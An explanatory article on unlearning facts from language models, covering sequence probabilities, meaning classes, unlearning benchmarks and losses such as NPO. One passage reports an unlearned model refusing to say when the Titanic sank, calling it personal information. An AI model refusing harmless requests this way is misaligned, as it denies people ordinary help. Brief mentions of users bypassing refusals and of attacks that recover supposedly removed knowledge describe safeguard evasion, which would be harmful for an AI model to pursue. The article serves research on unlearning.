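# Sequence-level forgetting in language models: why removing one fact means suppressing many token sequences

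## What does it mean for a language model to forget a fact?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or outputs specified information but keeps its other abilities. Researchers first developed it for classifiers, which sort an input into one of a fixed set of labels such as "cat" or "dog". Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write text instead. Text can state the same fact in a vast number of ways, so training that stops one sentence may leave the fact available in another. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023), one of the first works on the subject, gives the much larger number of possible outputs as a reason why unlearning is harder for language models than for classifiers.

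### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model uses the text so far to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Suppose someone asks where an invented novelist, Mara Velt, was born, and suppose the answer "In Lisbon" consists of three tokens: "In", "Lis" and "bon". The model gives "In" a probability of 0.8 as the first token. After "In" it gives "Lis" 0.5, and after "In Lis" it gives "bon" 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the three:

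P("In Lisbon" | question) = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36

(A real model also has to produce a marker that ends the answer, which adds one more factor. The example leaves it out.) For any prompt x and any answer of m tokens, the rule is

P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Since the factors multiply, lowering one lowers the probability of the whole answer. If further training cuts the probability of "Lis" from 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves the other two factors unchanged, the probability of "In Lisbon" falls from 0.36 to 0.072. The answer is much less likely but still possible. Other sentences that name Lisbon have their own probabilities, which the change may or may not affect.

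There are too many of these products to write out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of twenty tokens. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that the count quickly exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe as answers get longer. In practice, the way to learn about a model's distribution of answers is therefore to sample from it.

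Whether the model still states a fact therefore also depends on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so a prompt always gets the same answer. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs can give different answers. Suppose that after the extra training the candidates following "In" are "Porto" at 0.6, "Madrid" at 0.3 and "Lis" at 0.1. Greedy decoding now answers "In Porto" every time, and a tester who looks only at that answer will conclude that the model has forgotten the fact. Sampling still produces "In Lisbon" in about seven runs out of a hundred. Scholten and colleagues observe that most evaluations use greedy decoding, although most deployed models use sampling.

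Two common settings change the probabilities before a token is drawn. Temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they again add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probability of "Lis" in the example drops from 0.1 to about 0.02, and at T = 2 it rises to about 0.19. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.85 it keeps "Porto" and "Madrid" and discards "Lis", but with p = 0.95 "Lis" can still appear. The same model may output a fact under one setting and never under another, so readers need to know the settings to interpret a claim that it has forgotten something.

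### The retrained model as a standard

In the usual set-up, an engineer has a model, its training data, and a forget set, which contains the examples the model should forget. The retain set contains the examples used to preserve everything else. The standard of comparison is the retrained model, which the engineer would get by training from scratch without the forget set. Most unlearning methods adjust the existing model and aim to approximate the retrained model with much less compute.

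"Close" has a formal version, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take over from earlier work. Training involves chance, so both retraining and unlearning yield a spread of possible models. An unlearning method satisfies the definition if, for every set R of possible parameter values,

Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

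and the same holds with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the two procedures apart. Testing this on a language model would take many training runs of both kinds. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey, put the goal in terms of behaviour instead: find the model whose distribution of answers lies nearest to that of the retrained model.

The demand for unlearning began with privacy. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers often read it as covering models trained on the data, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that lawyers have not settled that reading. Enforcement is also unsettled. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the fine was overturned after a court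 challenge, according to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026). Copyright is another motive, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. A third is dangerous knowledge. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts that get around the refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes removing hazardous knowledge before release, so that a model cannot provide it even when someone bypasses its refusals.

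Retraining would meet some of these demands, but it is rarely practical, because it discards all the computation that went into the old model and has to be repeated as new requests arrive. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for erasure 31 days apart under a rule that allows 30 days for each, so the company cannot wait and handle both in one run. Even a company that could afford to retrain each time would have to find the data to remove. A model may have learned a fact from many documents, and *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares finding them all to searching for a needle in a haystack. Someone also has to decide what belongs in the forget set. Bogen and colleagues point out that an engineer can delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and still leave in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes.

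### Three goals under one name

Making a language model forget can mean any of three things. Document removal eliminates the influence of certain documents, so that the model is as it would have been without them. Fact removal eliminates the fact from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), whatever its source. Output suppression only keeps the fact out of what the model writes.

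Completely removing a document's influence from a model can leave the fact in place. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes that contains many circles and few stars. A model retrained without two of the circles and one star still classifies the missing circles correctly, because it learned about circles from the others, but it no longer recognises the star. They propose the word "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples, and would keep "unlearning" for removing everything the examples represent. By their account, a method can succeed at untraining even if the model still recognises the removed circles, since the retrained model recognises them too.

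*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing with text. The researchers trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Many had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Thorough filtering therefore worked for exact wording, but a fact should be harder to filter out, since a document can state it without sharing a phrase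 with the forget set.

Output suppression can likewise succeed while fact removal fails. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) measures this gap for three approaches: gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set; RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activity on hazardous text; and training on false facts. After an attack designed to recover hidden knowledge, models unlearned with each method regained at least 88% of their original accuracy on the supposedly forgotten questions. That figure applies to knowledge from the model's main training, and to cases where unlearning had left its other abilities intact. These methods are now old, but the result explains why Xu and colleagues do not accept a change in the weights alone as evidence of removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places most gradient-based methods on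 the lowest of three levels, behavioural suppression, below a middle level at which the knowledge is weaker but still present. An output filter is the clearest example of suppression without removal. As Bogen and colleagues note, a filter must be able to recognise Spiderman to block text about him, so the system as a whole keeps the information it withholds.

Stopping a model from reproducing a text or answering questions about it does not amount to document removal either. Lee and colleagues had a model unlearn the Harry Potter books with NPO, a method that lowers the probability of forget-set text, combined with ordinary training on the retain set. The model scored zero for reproducing passages and zero for answering questions about the books, whereas a model retrained without the books scored 28.9 on the questions. A statistical test could still detect signs that the books had been in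 the unlearned model's training data. Unlearning also lowered the model's score on material it was supposed to keep from 66.9 to 22.8.

A model may output a fact even after the fact has been removed from it. For example, a model with no record of a patient's illness may infer it when a user types in the patient's age and address, because the model has learned from the records of similar people. Bogen and colleagues use this example to argue that removing information from a model is different from keeping it out of the model's outputs.

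Which goal matters depends on why someone wants the fact forgotten. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require real removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. Yao and colleagues dropped the goal of matching a retrained model and asked only that answers to the unwanted prompts differ as much as possible from the unwanted outputs, even if the answers were gibberish. Removing the fact, if anyone could do it, would deal at once with every wording that draws on the weights, whereas suppressing outputs fails if a single wording still elicits the fact.

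### Four benchmarks

Most of the experiments on this problem use one of four public test sets.

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains 200 authors invented with the help of GPT-4, each with 20 question-and-answer pairs. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) first fine-tune a model (train it a little further) on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors exist nowhere else, making the retrained model for comparison takes only another round of fine-tuning, without the authors to be forgotten. Using invented authors also leaves open how well the results carry over to facts from a model's main training.

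MUSE uses two collections of real text. One is BBC news articles collected after August 2023, with a forget set of 0.8 million tokens. The other is the Harry Potter series, for which the paper gives 1.1 million tokens in one place and 3.3 million in another. MUSE tests whether a model continues passages word for word, whether it answers questions about them, and whether an outsider can detect that it trained on them. It also tests how unlearning affects the model's other knowledge, and how the results change with larger forget sets and repeated requests.

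The published version of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security; an earlier version had 4,157. Each question has four options. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge, or a step towards it, because Li and colleagues did not want to publish the dangerous material itself. The format tests whether a model can pick the right option, but not what it would write when given no options.

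RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) targets what existing models have already learned about 200 famous people. Jin and colleagues supply only each person's name and a short description, with no forget set or retain set to train on. They test forgetting with 13,131 probes: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts, which include role-play and questions asked in reverse. Another 11,379 probes test whether the model retains facts about closely related subjects.

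## How many token sequences express one fact?

TOFU stores one reference answer for each question. The probability that a model states the fact depends on that answer and on every other answer with the same meaning.

### The meaning class and the fact probability

The meaning class of a fact is the set of all answers that state it in reply to a given prompt. The fact probability is the total that the model gives to the whole set:

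P(fact | prompt) = Σ P(sequence | prompt), over every token sequence in the meaning class

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) use this sum in *Semantic Uncertainty* as the probability that a model produces any sequence with a given meaning. Each term is a product of next-token probabilities, like the one for "In Lisbon" above.

Suppose someone asks which language the invented novelist Mara Velt writes in, and the answer is Portuguese. A model might divide its probability like this:

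| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Portuguese" | 0.40 |
| "She writes in Portuguese" | 0.15 |
| "Mara Velt writes in Portuguese" | 0.10 |
| "Her novels are in Portuguese" | 0.05 |
| "The language of Camões" | 0.02 |
| All rarer wordings of the fact | 0.08 |
| All other answers | 0.20 |

The five wordings have a combined probability of 0.72, and the rare ones bring the fact probability to 0.80. A tester who checks only the reference answer, "Portuguese", finds 0.40, half the fact probability. Searching the model's output for the word "Portuguese" catches more wordings but still misses the fifth, which identifies the language by Portugal's national poet.

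These are probabilities of complete answers, including the marker that ends them. Without the marker, the probability of "Portuguese" would include the probability of "Portuguese, I think", and the sum would count the latter twice. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) proves that the probabilities of a set of strings add up to at most one if no string in the set is the beginning of another. The end marker ensures that no answer is the beginning of another.

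Which token sequences express a fact also depends on the prompt. "Yes" states the fact in reply to "Does Mara Velt write in Portuguese?" but not in reply to the original question. So a model gives a fact a separate probability for each prompt, which can be near zero for one question and high for another.

### Why the class is too large to list

Nearly all of the V^m possible sequences of m tokens, where V is the vocabulary size, are gibberish or about something else. But the sequences that mean that Velt writes in Portuguese are still too many to list, because each choice of wording multiplies their number. For example, an answer could use one of four openings (nothing, "I believe", "As far as I know", "From what I've read"), five ways to refer to the author, six verbs, three ways to name the language and five closing remarks. These combine into 1,800 answers, or 3,600 if the language can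 come either first or last.

Possible wordings also multiply in translation, as Dreyer and Marcu (2012) measured in *HyTER*. They took 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words, and had annotators enter alternative English translations for each phrase. For "the Italian prime minister", an annotator would enter "PM", "premier" and "head of government", and add the word order with "of Italy". Software then generated the combinations. For the Arabic sentences, one annotator's entries produced a median of 1.5 million translations per sentence. Combining phrases from all the annotators raised the median to 210 billion.

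Even these sets missed translations that people had written. Turning an independent human translation into the nearest one in the set took edits equal to 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were trivial, such as adding or removing an optional "the" or swapping "this" and "that". A list of paraphrases of a fact is likely to have similar gaps, though a five-word answer has fewer variants than a 24-word sentence.

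For short sentences, a few wordings tend to dominate. Mayhew, Bicknell and colleagues (2020), in *Simultaneous Translation and Paraphrase for Language Education*, released the lists of translations that the language-learning company Duolingo accepts in its exercises, weighted by how often learners give them. The lists average about 55 to 345 translations per prompt, depending on the language. For "is my explanation clear?" in Portuguese, the top three translations have weights of 0.267, 0.162 and 0.111, and the top eight add up to about 0.80 out of 1. The weights are based on square roots of the counts, so learners' real answers were more concentrated than the weights suggest. A language model may not distribute its answers as learners do, but the Velt example assumes the same shape, with a few common wordings and a long tail of rare ones. The tail has a probability of only 0.08 in that example,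 but it matters more in unlearning than this suggests, because training against the common wordings can shift probability to the rare ones.

### One string, many token sequences

Even a single string of letters can be written as more than one token sequence. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always cuts a given text the same way, but the model can produce that text from other tokens. For example, the Llama 2 tokenizer cuts the word "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but "Tok", "en" and "s" spell the same word. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report 52 ways to cut this word and more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to cut their paper's abstract. They prove that adding up the probabilities of all the ways to cut a string is #P-hard, a kind of counting problem for which no efficient method is known.

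The non-standard cuts usually carry very little probability, and they are a much smaller problem than different wordings. Geh and colleagues estimated the total probability of all cuts by sampling and never found it meaningfully higher than that of the standard cut alone. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) put the difference at no more than 0.5% of the log-likelihood in most cases, which would raise a probability of 0.40 to about 0.402. The gap grows with long, complex words and is occasionally extreme. Geh and colleagues report that one model gave the standard cut of "Hypnopaturist" 0.04% of the word's probability and another cut 99.5%. Such exceptions seem most likely for unusual surnames and chemical names, which are also what people ask models to forget. Still, a tester who samples answers and reads them as text includes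 every cut automatically.

A prompt can also be split into tokens in more than one way. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that models still perform well when questions are tokenized in non-standard ways, so the same words can be given to a model as many different token sequences.

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, never outputs exactly zero. Every sequence that states the fact therefore keeps some probability, unless a setting such as top-p discards it. Unlearning can make the fact's probability very low but not zero.

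### Competition between wordings

Researchers had already run into this problem in multiple-choice tests. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, discuss the question of what a human should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Usually, the software picks the option with the highest probability under the model. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible choice, but "puddle" can win because much of the probability for the idea of a bath goes to "bathtub", which is not on the list. Different strings for the same concept share a fixed amount of probability, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. In another example, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

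"Surface Form Competition" (Holtzman et al., 2021) warns that tests based on the probability of one wording can underrate models. In unlearning, the same mistake makes the method look more effective than it is, because a tester who finds one wording improbable may conclude that the fact has gone. The paper's correction divides each option's probability by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:", so that rare phrases don't lose merely because they are rare. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. The correction doesn't carry over to unlearning, because it gives a score for ranking options rather than the total probability of a meaning.

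Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote the idea down in terms of sets. For each option ℓ, let G(ℓ) be the set of all strings that mean the same as ℓ, including ℓ itself. The amount of competition is

Σ [P(G(ℓ) | prompt) − P(ℓ | prompt)], over all the options

If "Portuguese" were an option in a test about Velt, it would contribute 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 to the competition. Wiegreffe and colleagues concede that the formula requires knowing every member of each set, which is rarely possible. They instead use an upper bound, the total probability that falls outside the listed options. With this bound, they showed that competition was often too small to have changed a model's choice, and that putting more probability on the options did not always improve accuracy. These findings weaken Holtzman and colleagues' explanation of low test scores but do not affect the arithmetic.

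The same reasoning puts limits on a fact probability. Suppose a tester knows the five wordings of the Velt fact, which have a total probability of 0.72, and also knows that the model gives the wrong answer "Spanish" with probability 0.12. The fact probability must then lie between 0.72 and 0.88. These limits become much less useful after unlearning, because the wordings a tester knows are likely to be the ones that training suppressed. If the total for the five wordings falls to 0.02 and the probability of "Spanish" rises to 0.30, the fact probability could be anything from 0.02 to 0.70.

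### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues wanted class probabilities in order to tell when a model is unsure of an answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, comes to 0.94 for the three strings. But two of them mean the same. Grouping them gives "Paris" 0.9 and "London" 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues call this second figure semantic entropy:

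SE = −Σ P(class | prompt) × log P(class | prompt), over all the meaning classes

Kuhn and colleagues find the classes by sampling several answers and comparing them in pairs. Two answers belong to the same class if each entails the other, meaning that a reader could infer either from the other. The comparison includes the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a claim. A smaller language model, trained to recognise entailment, takes both question-and-answer pairs and classifies whether each entails the other. Because sameness of meaning is transitive, a new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing class. They checked the classifier against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. That is accurate enough for estimating uncertainty, but errors at that rate could obscure a leak that occurs once in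 a hundred answers.

The method then adds up the probabilities of the sampled sequences in each group. This sum leaves out wordings that were not sampled, and Kuhn and colleagues call it intractable to calculate the total probability of all correct answers. A simpler estimate comes from counting the sampled answers that express the fact, which doesn't require listing the wordings in advance. If 80 of 100 sampled answers say that Velt writes in Portuguese, the fact probability is about 0.80. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, use such counts on five commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude, whose internal probabilities are often hidden from users. Another language model sorts the answers into classes.

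Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer evidence that these totals reflect something real about a model. Their version of the definition assigns every string to a class using a "collapsing function" and adds up the probabilities of the strings in each class. They found that base models, which have had only next-token training, are well calibrated at the level of meaning, even though nobody trained them to be. When about 70% of a model's answers fall into one class, for example, that class is correct about 70% of the time. This calibration broke down after reinforcement learning for following instructions, and when models reasoned step by step before answering.

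Semantic entropy is a poor measure of forgetting. A model that always answers "Portuguese" and a model that always answers "Spanish" both have a semantic entropy of zero, although only the first reveals the fact. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to find arbitrary false answers, using how widely a model's answers spread across different meanings. Measuring forgetting requires the probability of one particular class of answers, those that state the fact.

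### Data unlearning and scope unlearning

In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) define unlearning using equivalence classes of sequences. They start with what they call data unlearning, which aims to reduce the probability of text like that in the forget set to a near-zero fraction of its original value, while keeping text like that in the retain set at least about as probable as before. Scope unlearning extends the forgetting goal to the scope, which is the set of all sequences that express the same unit of knowledge as some forget-set text "under the task".

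In the Velt example, data unlearning on the single answer "Portuguese" succeeds once its probability falls from 0.40 to nearly zero. Even if all that probability went to wrong answers, the model would still state the fact in 40% of runs. Scope unlearning requires the total probability of 0.80 to fall. It also covers questions, because the sequences in Liao and colleagues' definition can include the prompt, while a meaning class belongs to only one prompt.

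Suppression must be measured against each wording's earlier probability, because long answers all have tiny probabilities to begin with. If the rule were that each wording must stay below 0.0001, a model could satisfy it and still state the fact in half of its answers, since ten thousand wordings at 0.00005 each add up to 0.5. If instead every wording falls to at most 1% of its earlier probability, the total also falls to at most 1% of what it was.

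Liao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that had unlearned hazardous biology through NPO. Asked in English how one type of bacterial secretion system differs from similar systems, it produced only line breaks. Asked in Spanish, it produced fluent text, which they take as a sign that the knowledge had survived. But the text they print is about a patient's tumours and does not answer the question, so the example shows only that the training changed the model's behaviour more in English than in Spanish. Liao and colleagues also used greedy decoding, partly to avoid low-probability events, so they would not have seen the rarer wordings that count towards the sum.

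Someone has to decide how much the phrase "under the task" covers. Liao and colleagues tried two descriptions of the scope on TOFU, "author profile" and "personal information". With "personal information", the broader description, a judge model's rating for the specificity of answers to unrelated questions fell from 4.23 to 2.31 out of 10. The tested model declined to say when the Titanic sank, saying that this might be personal information.

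### When two answers count as the same

Partition theories of questions in linguistics make this choice explicit. *Question meaning = resolution conditions* traces them to Groenendijk and Stokhof, among others. In these theories, the meaning of a question is a division of the possible states of the world into groups, where two states belong to the same group if the true and complete answer is the same in both. Suppose Velt writes in Portuguese in one state and in Spanish in another. The two states are in different groups for the question "Which language does Velt write in?" but in the same group for "Does Velt write in a Romance language?", since the answer is yes in both. Whether two answers are equivalent thus depends on the question, so an engineer has to choose the question before the meaning class has a definite boundary.

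The theory also covers answers that give too little or too much information. According to the lecture slides *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2*, a full answer picks out exactly one group, a partial answer is compatible with several, and an over-answer says more than the question asked. Kuhn and colleagues' strict test, which requires entailment in both directions, would treat an over-answer as different in meaning from the full answer. For example, "She writes in Portuguese and lives in Porto" entails "She writes in Portuguese", but the reverse does not hold. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by checking only whether two strings give the same answer to the question. An answer leaks a fact if a reader can infer the fact from it, so entailment in one direction is enough.

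Unlearning researchers have not settled on one rule. Many of them use a judge, a language model with written instructions for deciding whether an answer reveals the fact, and the instructions differ. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) tells its judge to reject a match if the second sentence omits a key fact or adds a new one. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) asks whether the response contains the reference answer. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) counts partial disclosure as a leak. Taken literally, the three rules would treat answers about Velt as follows, with "She writes in Portuguese" as the reference answer:

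| Model's answer | *Knowledge Beyond Language*: same meaning? | *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*: leak? | *Decouple to Forget*: leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Velt writes in Portuguese" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Portuguese, and she lives in Porto" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "A Romance language" | No | No | Probably |
| "Not Spanish" | No | No | Unclear |

Other researchers grade responses on a scale. For questions about hazardous knowledge, *Leak@k* (2025) gives a middle grade to responses that offer relevant knowledge but don't directly support the correct answer. *CiPO* (2026) uses a judge to score a model's written reasoning from 0 to 1, and hints and indirect reconstructions of the fact raise the score. Fact probabilities computed under different scoring rules are not comparable.

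Hints can reveal a fact even if the model never outputs it. Suppose a questioner thinks Velt writes in one of eight equally likely languages, four of them Romance languages. A reliable "Not Spanish" raises the chance of Portuguese from one in eight to one in seven, and a reliable "A Romance language" raises it to one in four. If seven replies each rule out a different wrong language, the questioner knows the answer, even though none of the replies contains it and the fact probability is practically zero. A model that never learned the fact can also output "Not Spanish" by luck, so the test is whether the unlearned model's hints are right more often than the retrained model's.

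One way to keep track of hints is to count the probability that falls outside the meanings a researcher has defined. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) puts all of this probability in one category, called "unexpressed mass". For Velt, the original model would have 0.80 on Portuguese, 0.12 on Spanish and 0.08 unexpressed. That 0.08 may come from refusals, which reveal nothing, or from hints, and researchers have to read the answers to find out which.

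## Where does the probability go when one answer is suppressed?

A model's probabilities for all the possible answers to a prompt add up to one. If training makes "Portuguese" less likely as the answer to the question about Mara Velt, the other answers together gain the probability it loses. These could be wrong answers, refusals, gibberish or other ways of saying that she writes in Portuguese. The most common unlearning methods don't specify which of these become more likely.

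### Four formulas for pushing an answer down

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each meant to reduce a number called the loss. The ordinary loss for an answer y to a prompt x is −log P(y | x), which shrinks as the answer becomes more likely. Unlearning methods use other losses. In the table below, P is the current probability of the reference answer, P₀ is its probability before unlearning, and m is its length in tokens. The engineer chooses the settings β and λ.

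| Method | Loss for each forget-set answer | Strength of the push (gradient ascent = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log P | 1 |
| Gradient difference | log P, plus λ × the ordinary loss on the retain set | 1 |
| NPO | (2/β) × log(1 + (P/P₀)^β) | 2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β) |
| SimNPO | (2/β) × log(1 + P^(β/m)) | (1/m) × 2P^(β/m) / (1 + P^(β/m)) |

Gradient ascent flips the sign of the ordinary loss. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing the answer's probability down at full strength even when it is almost zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that on TOFU, the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse.

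Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, which only partly protects the model's other knowledge. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates.

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) to address the collapse. It adapts direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, making the one that people preferred more likely and the other less likely. NPO uses only a rejected answer, which comes from the forget set. Its loss cannot fall below zero, and its push against the answer weakens as the answer's probability P falls below its starting value P₀. If "Portuguese" starts at 0.40 and β is 1, the push starts at a full strength of 1, then weakens to 0.18 when the probability reaches 0.04 and to 0.02 when it reaches 0.004. With β =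 0.1, the push at 0.04 is still 0.89, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

NPO measures progress against the original model, so it treats an answer whose probability has fallen from 0.40 to 0.04 as no less forgotten than one that has fallen from 0.004 to 0.0004, although sampling still produces the first in one run out of 25. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, therefore removed P₀. Their version, SimNPO, uses the answer's average probability per token, P^(1/m), which is 0.71 for "In Lisbon". (The full formula also has a margin, which is normally zero.) They included the factor 1/m to reduce the weight of long answers, because NPO had done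 worse on short ones. TOFU's forget quality score approaches 1 when an unlearned model is hard to tell from the retrained model, and NPO scored 0.81 on the longer half of the answers but 0.58 on the shorter half.

It is unclear whether NPO or SimNPO forgets more. When Fan and colleagues had a model forget 10 TOFU authors, SimNPO scored 0.99 for forget quality and NPO scored 0.79. Li and colleagues used a smaller model, 20 authors and a different score, which includes the probability of a paraphrased answer. In their test, SimNPO scored 0.35, and NPO scored 0.58, the same as the retrained model.

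The reference answer is the only answer to the forget-set question in any of the four losses, so none of them determines where the probability should go. Some other methods do, by training the model to give a replacement such as "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to reply "I don't know" to commonsense questions too.

### Removing wordings from the Velt example

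The simplest assumption is that the remaining answers keep their proportions to one another. This happens if software rejects every answer that reads "Portuguese" and samples again. This divides each remaining probability by the sum of the remaining probabilities. The table applies this calculation to the five wordings of the Velt fact.

| Answer | Original | "Portuguese" removed | All five wordings removed |
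|---|---|---|---|
| "Portuguese" | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| "She writes in Portuguese" | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "Mara Velt writes in Portuguese" | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 |
| "Her novels are in Portuguese" | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0 |
| "The language of Camões" | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 |
| All rarer wordings of the fact | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| All other answers | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| **Fact probability** | **0.80** | **0.67** | **0.29** |

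Removing the reference answer takes away half of the fact probability, but the other wordings recover most of it, and the total only drops from 0.80 to 0.67. Removing all five wordings still leaves 0.29, because the rare wordings grow from 0.08 to fill part of the gap. In general, if the fact probability is F and the removed wordings had a combined probability of R, the new fact probability is

(F − R) / (1 − R)

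To bring the answer's probability down to 0.01 after renormalization in this example, an engineer would have to cut the original 0.80 to 0.002, about 1/400 of its value.

Suppression works even less well if the model originally gave the fact a higher probability. Suppose it assigns 0.98 to "Portuguese", 0.01 to other wordings of the fact and 0.01 to wrong answers. After "Portuguese" is removed, the model states the fact in half of its answers. That share depends entirely on how the last 0.02 was divided, which nobody would have noticed before unlearning because the model almost always answered "Portuguese".

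Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, derive the same rule for single tokens. If training drives the probability p_t of a target token to zero, a synonym with probability p_s rises to

p_s / (1 − p_t)

They call this weakness logit-ratio preservation. A logit is the raw score that the softmax receives for a token. They argue that gradient ascent mainly lowers the target's logit and does not directly change the gaps between the other logits. This argument holds only if the update changes all the other logits by the same amount, which an actual step of gradient ascent does not do.

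### One step of gradient ascent

Suppose the model has a separate logit z for each option and training can change each one freely. The softmax gives option j the probability

p_j = e^(z_j) / Σ e^(z_k), with the sum over all options k

so the loss for the target option t is

log p_t = z_t − log Σ e^(z_k)

The derivative of this loss is 1 − p_t with respect to the target's own logit and −p_j with respect to the logit of any other option j. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, by an amount that depends on the step size η:

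- the target's logit falls by η × (1 − p_t);
- every other logit rises by η × p_j.

The alternatives together gain exactly the probability that the target loses, and those that were already likely gain the most. The ratio of the probabilities of two alternatives, s and i, is multiplied by e^(η(p_s − p_i)), so the likelier one's relative advantage grows. Zhai and colleagues' proportional rule would keep this ratio constant, so it underestimates the most likely alternative's gain and overestimates the gains of rare ones.

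The difference grows with repeated steps. The next table treats each whole answer as one option and shows what happens when gradient ascent suppresses "Portuguese" with a step size of 1. "Spanish" starts at a probability of 0.12, and each rare answer is too unlikely for its logit to rise noticeably.

| Answer | Start | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Portuguese" | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
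| "She writes in Portuguese" | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Other wordings of the fact | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| "Spanish" | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| All other answers | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| **Fact probability** | **0.80** | **0.75** | **0.71** | **0.92** |

The probability of the fact falls to about 0.70 and then rises above its starting value. By the tenth step "Portuguese" has almost no probability, yet the model would state the fact more often than before unlearning. The outcome depends on which alternative was more likely at the start. If "Spanish" had started slightly above "She writes in Portuguese", it would eventually have taken nearly all the probability, and the probability of the fact would have fallen to almost zero.

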